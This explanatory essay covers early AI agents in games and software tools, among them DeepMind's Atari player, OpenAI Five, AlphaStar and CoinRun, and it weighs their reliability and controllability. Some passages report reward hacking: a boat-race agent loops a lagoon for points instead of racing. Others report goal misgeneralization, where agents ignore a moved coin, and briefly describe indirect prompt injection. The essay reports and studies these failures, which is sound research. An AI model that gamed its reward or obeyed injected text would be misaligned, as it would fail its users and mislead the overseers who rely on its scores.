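# Early AI agents in games and software tools, and what they show about the path to general agents

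## What an AI agent is, and the early systems examined

An AI agent is a computer system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out in pursuit of a goal. Its surroundings, called its environment, may be a video game, a web browser or a set of online services. An agent has to act again in whatever situation its last action produced, unlike a program that labels photographs, which is finished once it gives its answer.

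The idea of an AI agent is old. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's leading AI textbook had the phrase "intelligent agent" on its cover in 1995, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Between about 2013 and 2024, large neural networks became able to choose an agent's actions. The London laboratory DeepMind and the San Francisco company OpenAI trained programs to play video games. Researchers then gave language models a browser or access to online services, and by 2023 hobbyists were typing in a goal and running such models in a loop to pursue it.

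Many builders of the early systems wanted more than an agent that played one game well. In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a platform on which agents could practise on games and websites. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told MIT Technology Review at the time that the most important product would be general-purpose algorithms that could apply experience from many domains to a new problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes agents as moving rapidly from research prototypes to deployed systems that modify code and manage databases. These newer agents still run on the same loop as the early systems.

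### One turn of the loop

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, February 2015) describes a DeepMind program that played 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. One was Pong, in which each player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. The console draws 60 pictures a second. Software shrinks each one to 84 by 84 pixels in shades of grey and stacks the latest four to form the observation, since a single picture cannot show which way the ball is going.

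A neural network turns the stack into one number for each of the 4 to 18 actions a game allows. Each number estimates the future reward if the program takes that action next. The program almost always takes the action with the highest number, holds it for four frames, and then receives new pictures and any change in the score. This full turn lasts a fifteenth of a second.

Mnih and colleagues illustrate a Pong sequence in which the ball is heading towards the program's paddle and every action has a value of about 0.7. A moment later, the value of "up" is still high, but the value of "down" has fallen to −0.9 because moving down would miss the ball and lose a point. The program presses "up" and returns the ball.

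Another example is an assistant whose user wants a table for two near the station tonight. The assistant uses a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. The surrounding software puts a description of a plugin before the user's message. A plugin is an outside service that the model can call, and the description covers what the service offers and which details a request must contain. All of this text is the observation. The action is also text. Instead of replying to the user, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request with the place, the hour and the number of people. The model cannot send the request itself, so the software extracts it, passes it to the restaurant service and adds the service's answer to the text. The longer text is the next observation. If the answer is an empty list, the next action might be a second call with a later hour. If it contains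 restaurants, the next action is probably a sentence to the user.

The Pong player can only press one of a few buttons, and its worst outcome is a lost point, while the assistant can write anything, and some of what it writes may trigger spending. The assistant's observations also mix the user's requests with text from strangers. This makes it vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, an attack in which the model treats text on a web page or in a service's response as an instruction.

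Engineers call the software around a model its harness. It supplies the observations, memory and tools, and executes the actions. Harnesses matter more than their modest role suggests, even in the first Atari work. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that gave the network every fourth frame of a game. In Space Invaders, the enemy lasers blink, and they were missing from those frames, so no amount of training would have taught the network to dodge them. The program used every third frame for that game instead.

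### Where the choices come from

An agent's policy is the learned rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. In the Atari player, the policy is the network plus the rule of choosing the action with the highest number. In the restaurant assistant, it is the language model together with whatever text the harness has supplied.

One way to get a policy is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. After each action the program receives a reward, a number such as the change in score, and training makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. Reward may come long after the action that earned it, so the Atari player works with a discounted total:

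R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the next step, r₁ the one after, and γ (gamma) is a discount, set at 0.99. A point that is a hundred decisions away, or just under seven seconds, counts for a little more than a third of a point now. The network's number for an action is its estimate of this total, written Q(s, a) for action a in situation s. If the estimates were perfect, they would satisfy

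Q(s, a) = the average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. In words, an action is worth what it brings at once plus the discounted worth of the best move afterwards. Training plays the game, compares the two sides, and nudges the network so that the gap between them shrinks. The presses are entirely random at first. After a million frames of training one press in ten is still random, so that the program keeps trying things its current estimates would rule out.

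A reward is only a stand-in for what the designers want. During training, Mnih and colleagues set every gain to +1 and every loss to −1, because scores differ so much between games and a common scale made learning easier. They note that this prevented the program from distinguishing large rewards from small ones. The distortion was deliberate and mild, but anyone who trains an agent on a numerical reward has to consider what that reward fails to measure.

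Imitation learning needs no reward. The developers record what people did in each situation and train the policy to reproduce it. This helps when nobody can write down a score, or when random button presses would almost never succeed. By itself, though, it doesn't train the policy to do better than the people in the recordings.

Language models learn to predict an enormous amount of text, including travel advice, computer code and descriptions of how web services work. Developers can therefore describe a situation in words, ask the model for the next action, and often get something usable without any training in that environment.

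### Loose and strict definitions

Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. The loosest definition in wide use is Russell and Norvig's, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote alongside six others. It counts as an agent anything that senses its surroundings and does something to them. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) note that a thermostat meets this definition. They prefer to treat being "agentic" as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if its environment and goals are more complex, if it needs less supervision, or if the language model's output determines the next step.

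*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a much stricter definition, under which a system is an agent only if it would change its policy when its actions began to affect the world differently. If a heater were altered so that it cooled the room, a thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. Most trained game players also fail this test, because their policy is frozen once training ends. If "up" began to move the Pong paddle down, the network would keep pressing "up". Kenton and colleagues do count the policy and its training process together as an agent, since retraining in the altered game would produce a different policy. The test is meant to distinguish systems that direct their effects on the world from things that are useful by luck, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe.

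A language model in a harness is harder to classify. Its network is also frozen, but an error message in its input can change what it does next, so it would probably pass the test for some changes but not others.

Other definitions depend on the kind of work a system does. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) excludes ChatGPT on its own but includes a system that carries out a whole literature review from a single request. *Active Inference* (2026) objects that the field settled for the weaker of two definitions by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, and that its main ingredients, autonomy and goal-directedness, cannot do everything a concept of agency should do. That may be right as philosophy, but the loop is enough for comparing how systems behave. It covers both the frozen Atari player and the assistant, and if it also covers thermostats,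 that matters little for this purpose.

### The systems

Eleven names recur in the early record. One of them, OpenAI's *Universe*, differs from the rest because its package description presents it as a platform for training and measuring agents rather than a single trained agent. Clark (2016), in *Issue 19* of the newsletter *Import AI*, took the effort OpenAI had put into Universe as a sign that environments and computing power were becoming strategically more important than fixed datasets.

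| Year | System | What it observed | What it could do | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Atari player (DeepMind) | Last four screen images | 4 to 18 joystick actions | Reinforcement learning on the score, with a separate network for each game |
| 2016 | Universe (OpenAI) | Screen pixels | Keystrokes and mouse clicks | None of its own; open to reinforcement-learning agents |
| 2018 | OpenAI Five | Dota 2 game data, as numbers | Orders to a team of five heroes | Reinforcement learning in games against itself |
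| 2019 | AlphaStar (DeepMind) | StarCraft II units and map, as game data | Orders to units and buildings | Imitation of human games, then reinforcement learning |
| 2021 | WebGPT (OpenAI) | Web pages as plain text | Search, follow links, quote, answer | Language model, imitation of human browsing, then human judgements of answers |
| 2022 | Gato (DeepMind) | Images, text, robot sensor readings | Button presses, words, robot movements | Imitation, mostly of recordings of other trained programs |
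| 2022 | VPT (OpenAI) | Minecraft screen | Keyboard and mouse | Imitation of online videos, then reinforcement learning |
| 2023 | ChatGPT plugins (OpenAI) | User's messages, plugin descriptions, replies from services | Tool calls to outside services | Existing language model, with each plugin described to it in text |
| 2023 | Auto-GPT (open-source project) | User's goal, stored notes, results of earlier steps | Web searches, file changes, running code | None of its own; prompts to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model |
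| 2023 | Voyager (Nvidia and university researchers) | Minecraft's state as text, error messages | Short programs that move a character | None of its own; prompts to GPT-4 and a library of saved programs |
| 2024 | SIMA (Google DeepMind) | Screen image and a written instruction | Keyboard and mouse | Imitation of human players in several games |

Over this decade, much of the learning came to happen outside the agent's own environment. The Atari player began by pressing buttons at random and learned only from the game it was playing, whereas Auto-GPT and Voyager used what GPT-4 had already learned from text.

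Gato and SIMA were attempts at a generalist agent, one trained system meant to handle many different environments and tasks. In older sources, "general" can describe the learning method rather than the trained system. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) called the Atari player a "general purpose learning agent". DeepMind used the same learning method for every game but trained a new network on each one, and a network trained on Pong was no use for Breakout.

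### Reliability and controllability

Reliability is how consistently an agent completes a task across repeated attempts and small changes in conditions. An assistant that books the right flight three times in five is unreliable. Controllability is how well people can direct, limit, correct and stop an agent. An assistant that always books a flight when the user asked only for prices is hard to control, even though its behavior is predictable.

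Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference by running a task several times, taking the fraction p of successful runs, and scoring the consistency of the outcome as (2p − 1)². The assistant that succeeds in three of five runs has p = 0.6 and scores 0.04 out of 1. The assistant that always buys a ticket scores 1, whether a grader marks all of its runs as failures or all as successes. Any agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

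Their account of reliability also covers what happens when a tool times out or a user rewords a request ("cancel my subscription" or "end my plan"), and whether an agent's stated confidence matches its record. They count violations of set limits, such as a ban on unauthorised actions, but classify these under safety and exclude them from the overall reliability score. They argue that an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They don't cover deliberate attacks. Staying within limits and resisting hostile text fit better under controllability.

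Reliability and control overlap. An assistant that respects a spending limit only four times in five is unreliable at following a rule meant to control it. But the two kinds of failure need different remedies. A user can retry a failed price search, but trying again doesn't undo the purchase of an unwanted ticket. Control is also compatible with autonomy, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe as the capacity to act without external direction. An assistant might work alone for an hour and still stop as soon as its user tells it to.

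### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about the early agents comes in very different forms. Matches against human players measure skill under fixed rules, and tests on altered versions of the same games show how far that skill depended on the details. Researchers have also tested agents in environments held out of training and run ablation studies, in which they remove one component and test the system again. Laboratory trials with browsers and tools come closer to ordinary use, and deployment records cover what happened once the public had the products. The most direct evidence on reliability comes from repeated trials of one task and from time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. The closest evidence on controllability comes from attacks, from simulated tests that give an agent the chance to exceed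 its instructions, and from reports of real incidents. Theoretical arguments about how general agents would come about differ somewhat from the rest, because they were first made about systems that nobody had yet built. The early record can count for or against these arguments but can't settle them.

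## Matches against human players in Atari, Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Mnih and colleagues compared the scores of DeepMind's Atari program with those of a professional games tester on the same 49 games, but the program never played against a person. OpenAI Five played against people in Dota 2, and AlphaStar did so in StarCraft II. Both games have professional players and large prizes.

### Learning Atari from the score

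Training corrects the Atari network's value for a button in small steps:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The difference in brackets between what followed the press and the old estimate is the error. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of the error to correct at once.

Suppose the ball in Pong is approaching and the network's estimate for "up" is 0.70. The program presses "up". Nobody scores, so r is 0, and in the next situation the best button has a value of 0.90. With γ at 0.99, the target for "up" is 0 + 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, which is 0.191 above the old estimate. If α is 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.0191, to about 0.72. The program may not score the point until several seconds later. Scoring raises the value of the press just before it, and many later corrections raise the values of earlier presses, back to the moment when the paddle had to start moving.

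Correcting one of a network's values also shifts its estimates for similar-looking screens, because the same weights produce all of them. This lets the program handle screens it has never seen, but it can also make training unstable. Mnih and colleagues therefore used experience replay, in which the program stores its past turns and trains on random samples of them, since the latest few turns all look alike. Performance dropped severely when replay was switched off, according to Kumaran and Hassabis.

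Games differ widely in how they award points, so the researchers put every result on a common scale:

100 × (program's score − random play's score) / (tester's score − random play's score)

In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play scored 1.7, the human tester 31.8 and the program 401.2. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester's score is 100%, the program scored 1,327%. Mnih and colleagues set the threshold for human level at 75%, and the program passed it in 29 of the 49 games. (*Learning to Play* (2026) mistakenly gives 49, the number of games tested.) The tester had practised each game for about two hours and the program for about 38 days of playing time, so the result compares their skill after practice, not how fast they learned.

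The program scored 0% on Montezuma's Revenge. The character has to climb down ladders and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key, which brings the first points, and random button presses almost never get that far. When every reward is zero and every estimate is near zero, the error in the bracket is also near zero, so the program has nothing to learn from. It scored 2% on Private Eye, another game with rare rewards. The same learning rule had worked very well in Breakout, where points come within seconds.

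### OpenAI Five and self-play

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. Its opponent improves as it does, so the games stay close enough to learn from, and the agent needs no recordings of human play. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used self-play to train OpenAI Five to play Dota 2. In this game, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. OpenAI Five makes roughly 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess.

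The agent played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. OpenAI did not rely on wins alone as the reward. It added smaller rewards for things such as collecting resources, and subtracted whatever the other side had earned. Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes, which raised the question of who should get the credit. OpenAI's answer was a setting it called team spirit, τ (tau):

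hero's reward = (1 − τ) · own reward + τ · team average

In Dota 2, τ set how much of their reward the five heroes on a team shared. If one hero earned 1 and the others earned nothing, that hero kept all of it at τ = 0, while each of the five got 0.2 at τ = 1. A low τ early in training gave each hero a clearer signal about its own fighting. The goal was to reach τ = 1, because heroes win or lose as a team.

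OpenAI Five also had to look much further ahead than the Atari player. Berner and colleagues measure this horizon as T / (1 − γ), where T is the time between decisions and γ is the discount factor. The Atari player's horizon was a little under 7 seconds. OpenAI Five started with about 3 minutes, and a skilled version improved further when training resumed with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes.

In 2018, OpenAI said its Dota 2 system trained by playing 180 years of games every day. By the time of the system's match against the world champions, the company put the total at 45,000 years over ten months, TechCentral reported.

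The conditions favoured the agent in several ways:

- Players normally choose from 117 heroes. OpenAI Five supported 17, and OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once.
- The agent read about 16,000 values directly from the game instead of looking at the screen. It received everything visible to its team at every step, while a person has to click around the map to find it.
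- Hand-written rules decided which items to buy and controlled the courier that delivers them.
- Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds. Berner and colleagues give about 250 for a typical person responding to something they see, and could not find reliable figures for Dota professionals.

Berner and colleagues argue that the difference in how the agent and humans receive information did not bias the comparison much. They also had a practical reason for not using screen images, since drawing every frame of every training game would have made the project need many times more computation.

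| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost by OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | Team of Dota commentators | 2–1 |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| August 22–23, 2018 | Pain Gaming and Chinese Legends, at The International | 0–2 |
| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| April 13, 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

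All five losses came in August 2018, in games that lasted more than 35 minutes. Berner and colleagues write that the early agent favored big group fights. It won quickly if these went well, but could not recover if the other team avoided them and pulled ahead. The one loss to the commentators came in the game where the audience had picked the heroes.

The twelve straight wins that followed set a lower bound on the agent's skill but are little evidence of its upper limit. After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a new agent, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Rerun's training used about a fifth of the computing power the earlier agent's had, and it won more than 98% of its games against the agent that had beaten the champions.

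### The public games

Two games against OG are a small sample, and OG had little chance to study its opponent. OpenAI knew from an earlier program for one-on-one Dota that clever strategies could exploit a strong agent. When it announced the Arena, which was open to anyone from April 18 to 21, 2019, OpenAI said it did not know how exploitable OpenAI Five was.

In total, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. Berner and colleagues counted as wins the 3,140 games that people abandoned, some right after choosing heroes. Among the games that people played to the end, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. It won this consistently even though many of the players were trying to find weaknesses in it.

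OpenAI's bot lost 42 games to 29 teams, and one team won ten of them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports reported that a team won ten in a row by split-pushing, which means attacking along several paths at once instead of meeting the enemy in one large fight. These players more likely found a repeatable strategy than got lucky. If the bot had the same 0.6% risk of losing every game, ten straight losses to one team would be practically impossible. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

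It also fits what Berner and colleagues say of the final agent, which still relied heavily on large group battles. In self-play, the agent probably met few opponents who refused such battles as stubbornly as this team did. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was more positive. PCGamesInsider.biz reported him saying that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that human-programmed game bots suffer from. Both readings can be right. Split-pushing takes skill and coordination, and more than 99% of the teams never won a game. But an agent that wins 99.4% of its games overall can still lose almost every game to a team that knows its weakness.

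### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind had run into a related problem with StarCraft II, where each player builds a base, gathers resources and commands an army. Strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. An agent that trains only against its latest copy may learn to beat paper, then scissors, then rock, and end up where it started. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues tested plain self-play in a simplified setup and found that it produced strong agents that were worse at beating their own past versions.

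DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human play, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. This alone brought it to a rating above 84% of human players. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning in what it called a league, where main agents were trained to beat all the other agents. Main exploiters played only against the main agents, to find weaknesses that the main agents would then have to fix. League exploiters were trained to find strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

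A main agent played 35% of its games against itself and chose opponents for another 50% by difficulty. The chance of meeting an opponent was proportional to

(1 − the agent's win rate against it)ᵖ

where p sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With p at 2, an opponent that the agent beats nine times in ten gets a weight of 0.01, and one that it beats half the time gets 0.25, so the second turns up 25 times as often. An opponent that the agent always beats never turns up at all. The remaining games went mostly to past exploiters and to old opponents that the agent had forgotten how to beat.

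The league trained twelve agents for 44 days, each playing 16,000 matches at once, and accumulated almost 900 saved players. Vinyals and colleagues found about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league that involved at least one exploiter, but only around 200 among the main agents alone. League training seems to have mostly kept the main agents out of such cycles, at least against the strategies the league contained.

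DeepMind first showed an early version of AlphaStar, its StarCraft II agent, in matches played in December 2018. It beat two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, 5–0 each. However, Wünsch was not playing his usual race (StarCraft's term for a faction), and the agent could see all of the visible map at once, without moving a camera. Komincz later won the only game against a prototype that had to use a camera.

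The final version of AlphaStar worked under tighter limits. It had to move a camera like a human player and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It reacted with a delay of about 110 milliseconds, on top of the pauses it chose between observations, which averaged 370 milliseconds. It still received lists of units instead of pixels. Wünsch judged the setup very fair, though he was on DeepMind's team and co-wrote the paper. In DeepMind's tests, the camera made the agent weaker. This gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's view that reading everything at once made little difference in Dota 2, although the games may be too different for the effect to carry over.

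AlphaStar then played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official online service. With all three races, it was rated at Grandmaster level, the top league, and above 99.8% of about 90,000 active ranked players in Europe. It played the full game, without OpenAI's restrictions on what players could use. But the final ratings added only 30 games per race, and the opponents did not know whom they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions do not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly. OpenAI's Arena is much better evidence about exploitability, but weaker evidence about the full game because it kept the small hero pool.

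### What winning leaves open

A long series of wins shows that an agent can make thousands of good decisions in a row under the rules it trained on. A 99.4% success rate would score about 0.98 out of 1 on the consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use. Few of the later agents that use software tools come near that. But in a game, the agent always starts from a familiar position and finds out within the hour whether it won.

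The developers' choices suggest that they did not count on their agents to transfer what they had learned to new conditions. When Blizzard, the maker of StarCraft II, changed the set of maps a few weeks before the Battle.net test, DeepMind did not retrain AlphaStar and instead limited it to the four maps that remained from the old set. OpenAI needed more than twenty rounds of what it called surgery, adjusting the network so that training could continue after changes to the game or the agent. One new version of Dota 2 arrived eight days before the match against OG. Surprisingly, OpenAI Five could play alongside humans without further training, even though it had trained only with copies of itself as teammates. This shows transfer to new teammates within the same game, which is much more limited than transfer to a new game.

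Matches also show little about how agents handle unusual situations, because most opponents play conventionally. The split-pushing team is one exception, and amateurs later used similarly unusual play to beat superhuman Go programs.

These matches hardly tested whether agents follow instructions. OpenAI Five had no way to receive a request to spare an opponent or stop halfway through a game. During part of AlphaStar's training, DeepMind gave it a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which to construct buildings, and rewarded it for following that strategy. This shows that training can make a game agent steerable to some degree. But for the matches on Battle.net, DeepMind used the version that chose its own strategy, so the Grandmaster rating doesn't measure how well AlphaStar follows directions.

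### Language models at chess and other games

General language models, by contrast, take instructions in plain words and will attempt almost any game, but in the contests of 2025 and 2026 they played far worse than specialist programs.

In August 2025, eight models met in a three-day chess tournament on Kaggle, Google's data science platform, the BBC reported in *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*. OpenAI's o3 won its quarterfinal, semifinal and final 4–0, beating xAI's Grok 4 in the final, according to Chessdom. But the opposition was weak, and The Spectator called the general quality of play "woeful". Google, which organised the tournament, wrote in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that specialists such as Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every frontier model "without a doubt".

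The format partly explains this. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports that, for a later rating list, each pair of models played more than 40 matches using text alone, with no tools and no software to check whether a move was legal. A model has to keep track of the board through its own text, while Stockfish has an exact board in memory and searches enormous numbers of continuations before it moves.

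A tournament among language models only ranks them against each other, so games against other kinds of opponents are more informative. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games. None of them beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that picked its moves at random. After extra training on chess, a small model, Qwen3-8B, came close to much larger reasoning models, so part of the gap probably comes from a lack of practice rather than an inherent limit of language models. These results may be out of date, since newer models came out throughout 2026.

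Google has since extended the contests to games that depend less on exact calculation. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes a January 2026 ranking for Werewolf, in which players talk to work out who is secretly an enemy, and a new poker tournament. Both games hide information from the players, as Dota 2 and StarCraft II do. A single language model can enter all of these contests without separate training for each, which neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar could have done.

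## What happened when the games were altered

DeepMind and OpenAI mostly tested their agents in the games the agents had trained on. Other researchers first changed part of the game, such as the layout, the location of the reward or the opponent's style of play. An agent's mistakes in the changed game are often better evidence of what it has learned than another win in the original.

### Moved paddles and new levels

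A person who plays Breakout well would barely notice if the paddle sat a few pixels higher. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested this change on A3C, a deep reinforcement learning method newer than the one behind DeepMind's Atari player. They trained A3C on the standard layout for 200,000 frames, then scored it on altered layouts without further training. They compared it with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns cause-and-effect rules, such as that hitting a brick of a certain colour brings a point, and uses them to plan its moves.

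| Change to the game | A3C, screen image only | A3C, image plus labelled objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| One group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| No bricks, three balls to keep in play | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The figures are average scores per game. The Schema Network scored 36.33 on the standard layout, so most of the changes lowered its score only a little. Kansky and colleagues give no standard-layout score for A3C, so readers cannot calculate how far its score fell. They were also testing a rival to their own system. A3C's 200,000 frames of training were less than 1% of what DeepMind's Atari player had, so some of A3C's weakness may come from too little training.

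The result makes sense given how such an agent learns. Its network maps pictures to button presses, and nothing in training requires it to represent the paddle as an object that the buttons move. If the paddle is always in the same row of pixels during training, a rule tied to that row earns as many points as a rule that would work wherever the paddle was.

Another test in the paper checked whether the agents had learned what earned points. During training, bricks were placed at random, with six colours earning a point and two losing one. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. A3C showed no preference for the good side. It averaged −3.80 when given only images, compared with 5.77 for the Schema Network.

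In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured the effect of new surroundings more systematically. They built CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to collect a coin at the far right. Software generates the levels, so new ones are always available. The researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels, then tested them on levels they had never seen. The smaller of the two networks below has the same three-layer design as DeepMind's Atari player.

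| Levels in training | Smaller network: training levels solved | Smaller network: new levels solved | Larger network: training levels solved | Larger network: new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |

An agent trained on 100 levels had largely learned those particular levels. Training on a greater variety of levels nearly closed the gap between performance on old levels and new ones, but the number needed depended on the game. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those mazes but only 87% of new ones, and the gap closed at about 128,000. Cobbe and colleagues also narrowed the gap without adding levels. Replacing some of the agent's chosen actions with random ones during training helped more than standard techniques borrowed from image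 recognition.

So this kind of brittleness comes partly from too little varied practice, which developers can fix if they can generate more. But the new CoinRun levels came from the same generator as the training levels. Kansky and colleagues changed Breakout in ways that had never occurred in training, and more practice on standard Breakout would probably not have helped.

### A boat race scored by points

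In Breakout and CoinRun, the score measures what the player is supposed to do. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes a game where it doesn't. In CoastRunners, a boat racing game that OpenAI ran on Universe, players are meant to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but they earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for making progress. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect finishing the race and included the game in an internal racing benchmark.

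The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time, just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The reward was a poor measure of what the designers wanted, a problem known as reward misspecification. OpenAI had not altered the game, and the agent was still skilled, with excellent timing in the lagoon. Nobody could have found this problem by looking at the score. A comparison like the one for the 49 Atari games would have listed this agent as better than a person at boat racing.

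DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a smaller reward on the way to the real objective. OpenAI Five's rewards for collecting resources had the same purpose. Shaping can change which strategy is best, and DeepMind notes that this risk arises when the rewards are not "potential-based". A potential-based reward has the form

bonus = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ (phi) is a value the designers assign to each situation, s is the situation before the action, s′ the one after, and γ the discount. Suppose Φ is the boat's distance along the course and ignore the discount. Moving from 300 to 400 metres earns 100, and drifting back to 300 costs 100. A full circle therefore earns nothing, however often the boat repeats it. The targets in CoastRunners paid out on every lap of the lagoon and the game never took the points back.

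Clark and Amodei suggested other remedies, such as training the agent to imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or having people judge how it plays. The agent could also train on many racing games and infer the usual goal of a race. They warned that this last approach could fail too, because an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat doing so as unimportant where the stakes are higher.

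This example is good evidence that a capable agent can score well while failing at the task. It doesn't show how common such failures are, because it covers one agent in one game and the post doesn't report how often training ended this way.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that reaches the end also reaches the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on normal levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else, and then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

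The best agents of Cobbe and colleagues solved 98% of new levels, but this doesn't show that they had learned to seek the coin. The coin was at the end of the new levels too, so an agent that had only learned to run right and stay alive would have done just as well.

The raw success rate after moving the coin can mislead because the coin often lies in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and its agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference could come from better survival skills, and it reports that the agent continued straight past coins.

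Langosco and colleagues then looked at what the agent had learned instead. The agent had an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values near the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. If the actor had been seeking the positions the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall even when the researchers made the wall permeable, but it ran through in all 114 cases. The actor and the critic had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

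Their other games produced similar results:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent that had trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests it went out of its way to collect all the keys, half of which were useless.

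Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what the reward was for. To make this precise, they compare two explanations of the path an agent takes. One is that it is pursuing some reward R, which gives

P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | R) · P(R)

where the sum runs over all the rewards it might be pursuing. The other is that the path came from a "device", a policy that isn't aimed at anything. Goal misgeneralization means that the agent earns little of the intended reward and yet, on average, the first explanation makes its path more probable than the second. On a small grid with a moved goal, a policy that went reliably to the old location was about eight million times more probable under the first explanation. For a policy that had memorised its moves and got stuck from a new starting point,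 the second explanation was the better one. The calculation is intractable for games as large as CoinRun, so there the label rests on watching what the agent does.

The moved coin differs from the earlier cases in this way:

| Case | Did the reward match the designers' aim? | Did the agent act skilfully? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout with a raised paddle | Yes | No | Low |
| Boat race | No | Yes | High |
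| CoinRun with the coin moved | Yes | Yes | Low |

A better reward would have fixed the boat race but not the coin problem, because the reward for the coin was already correct. Training contained no level in which running right and seeking the coin led to different results. Langosco and colleagues accept that descriptions other than "goal" might fit the agent's habit of running right, and their argument doesn't depend on the agent having anything like a desire. An agent that loses its skill causes accidents through incompetence, but one that keeps its skill can get a long way toward the wrong outcome, which makes it a problem of controllability more than reliability.

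Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. The maze agent, by contrast, kept using location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. In all of these experiments the researchers knew which two things to separate because they had linked them themselves, but a developer with a real task may not know.

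### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

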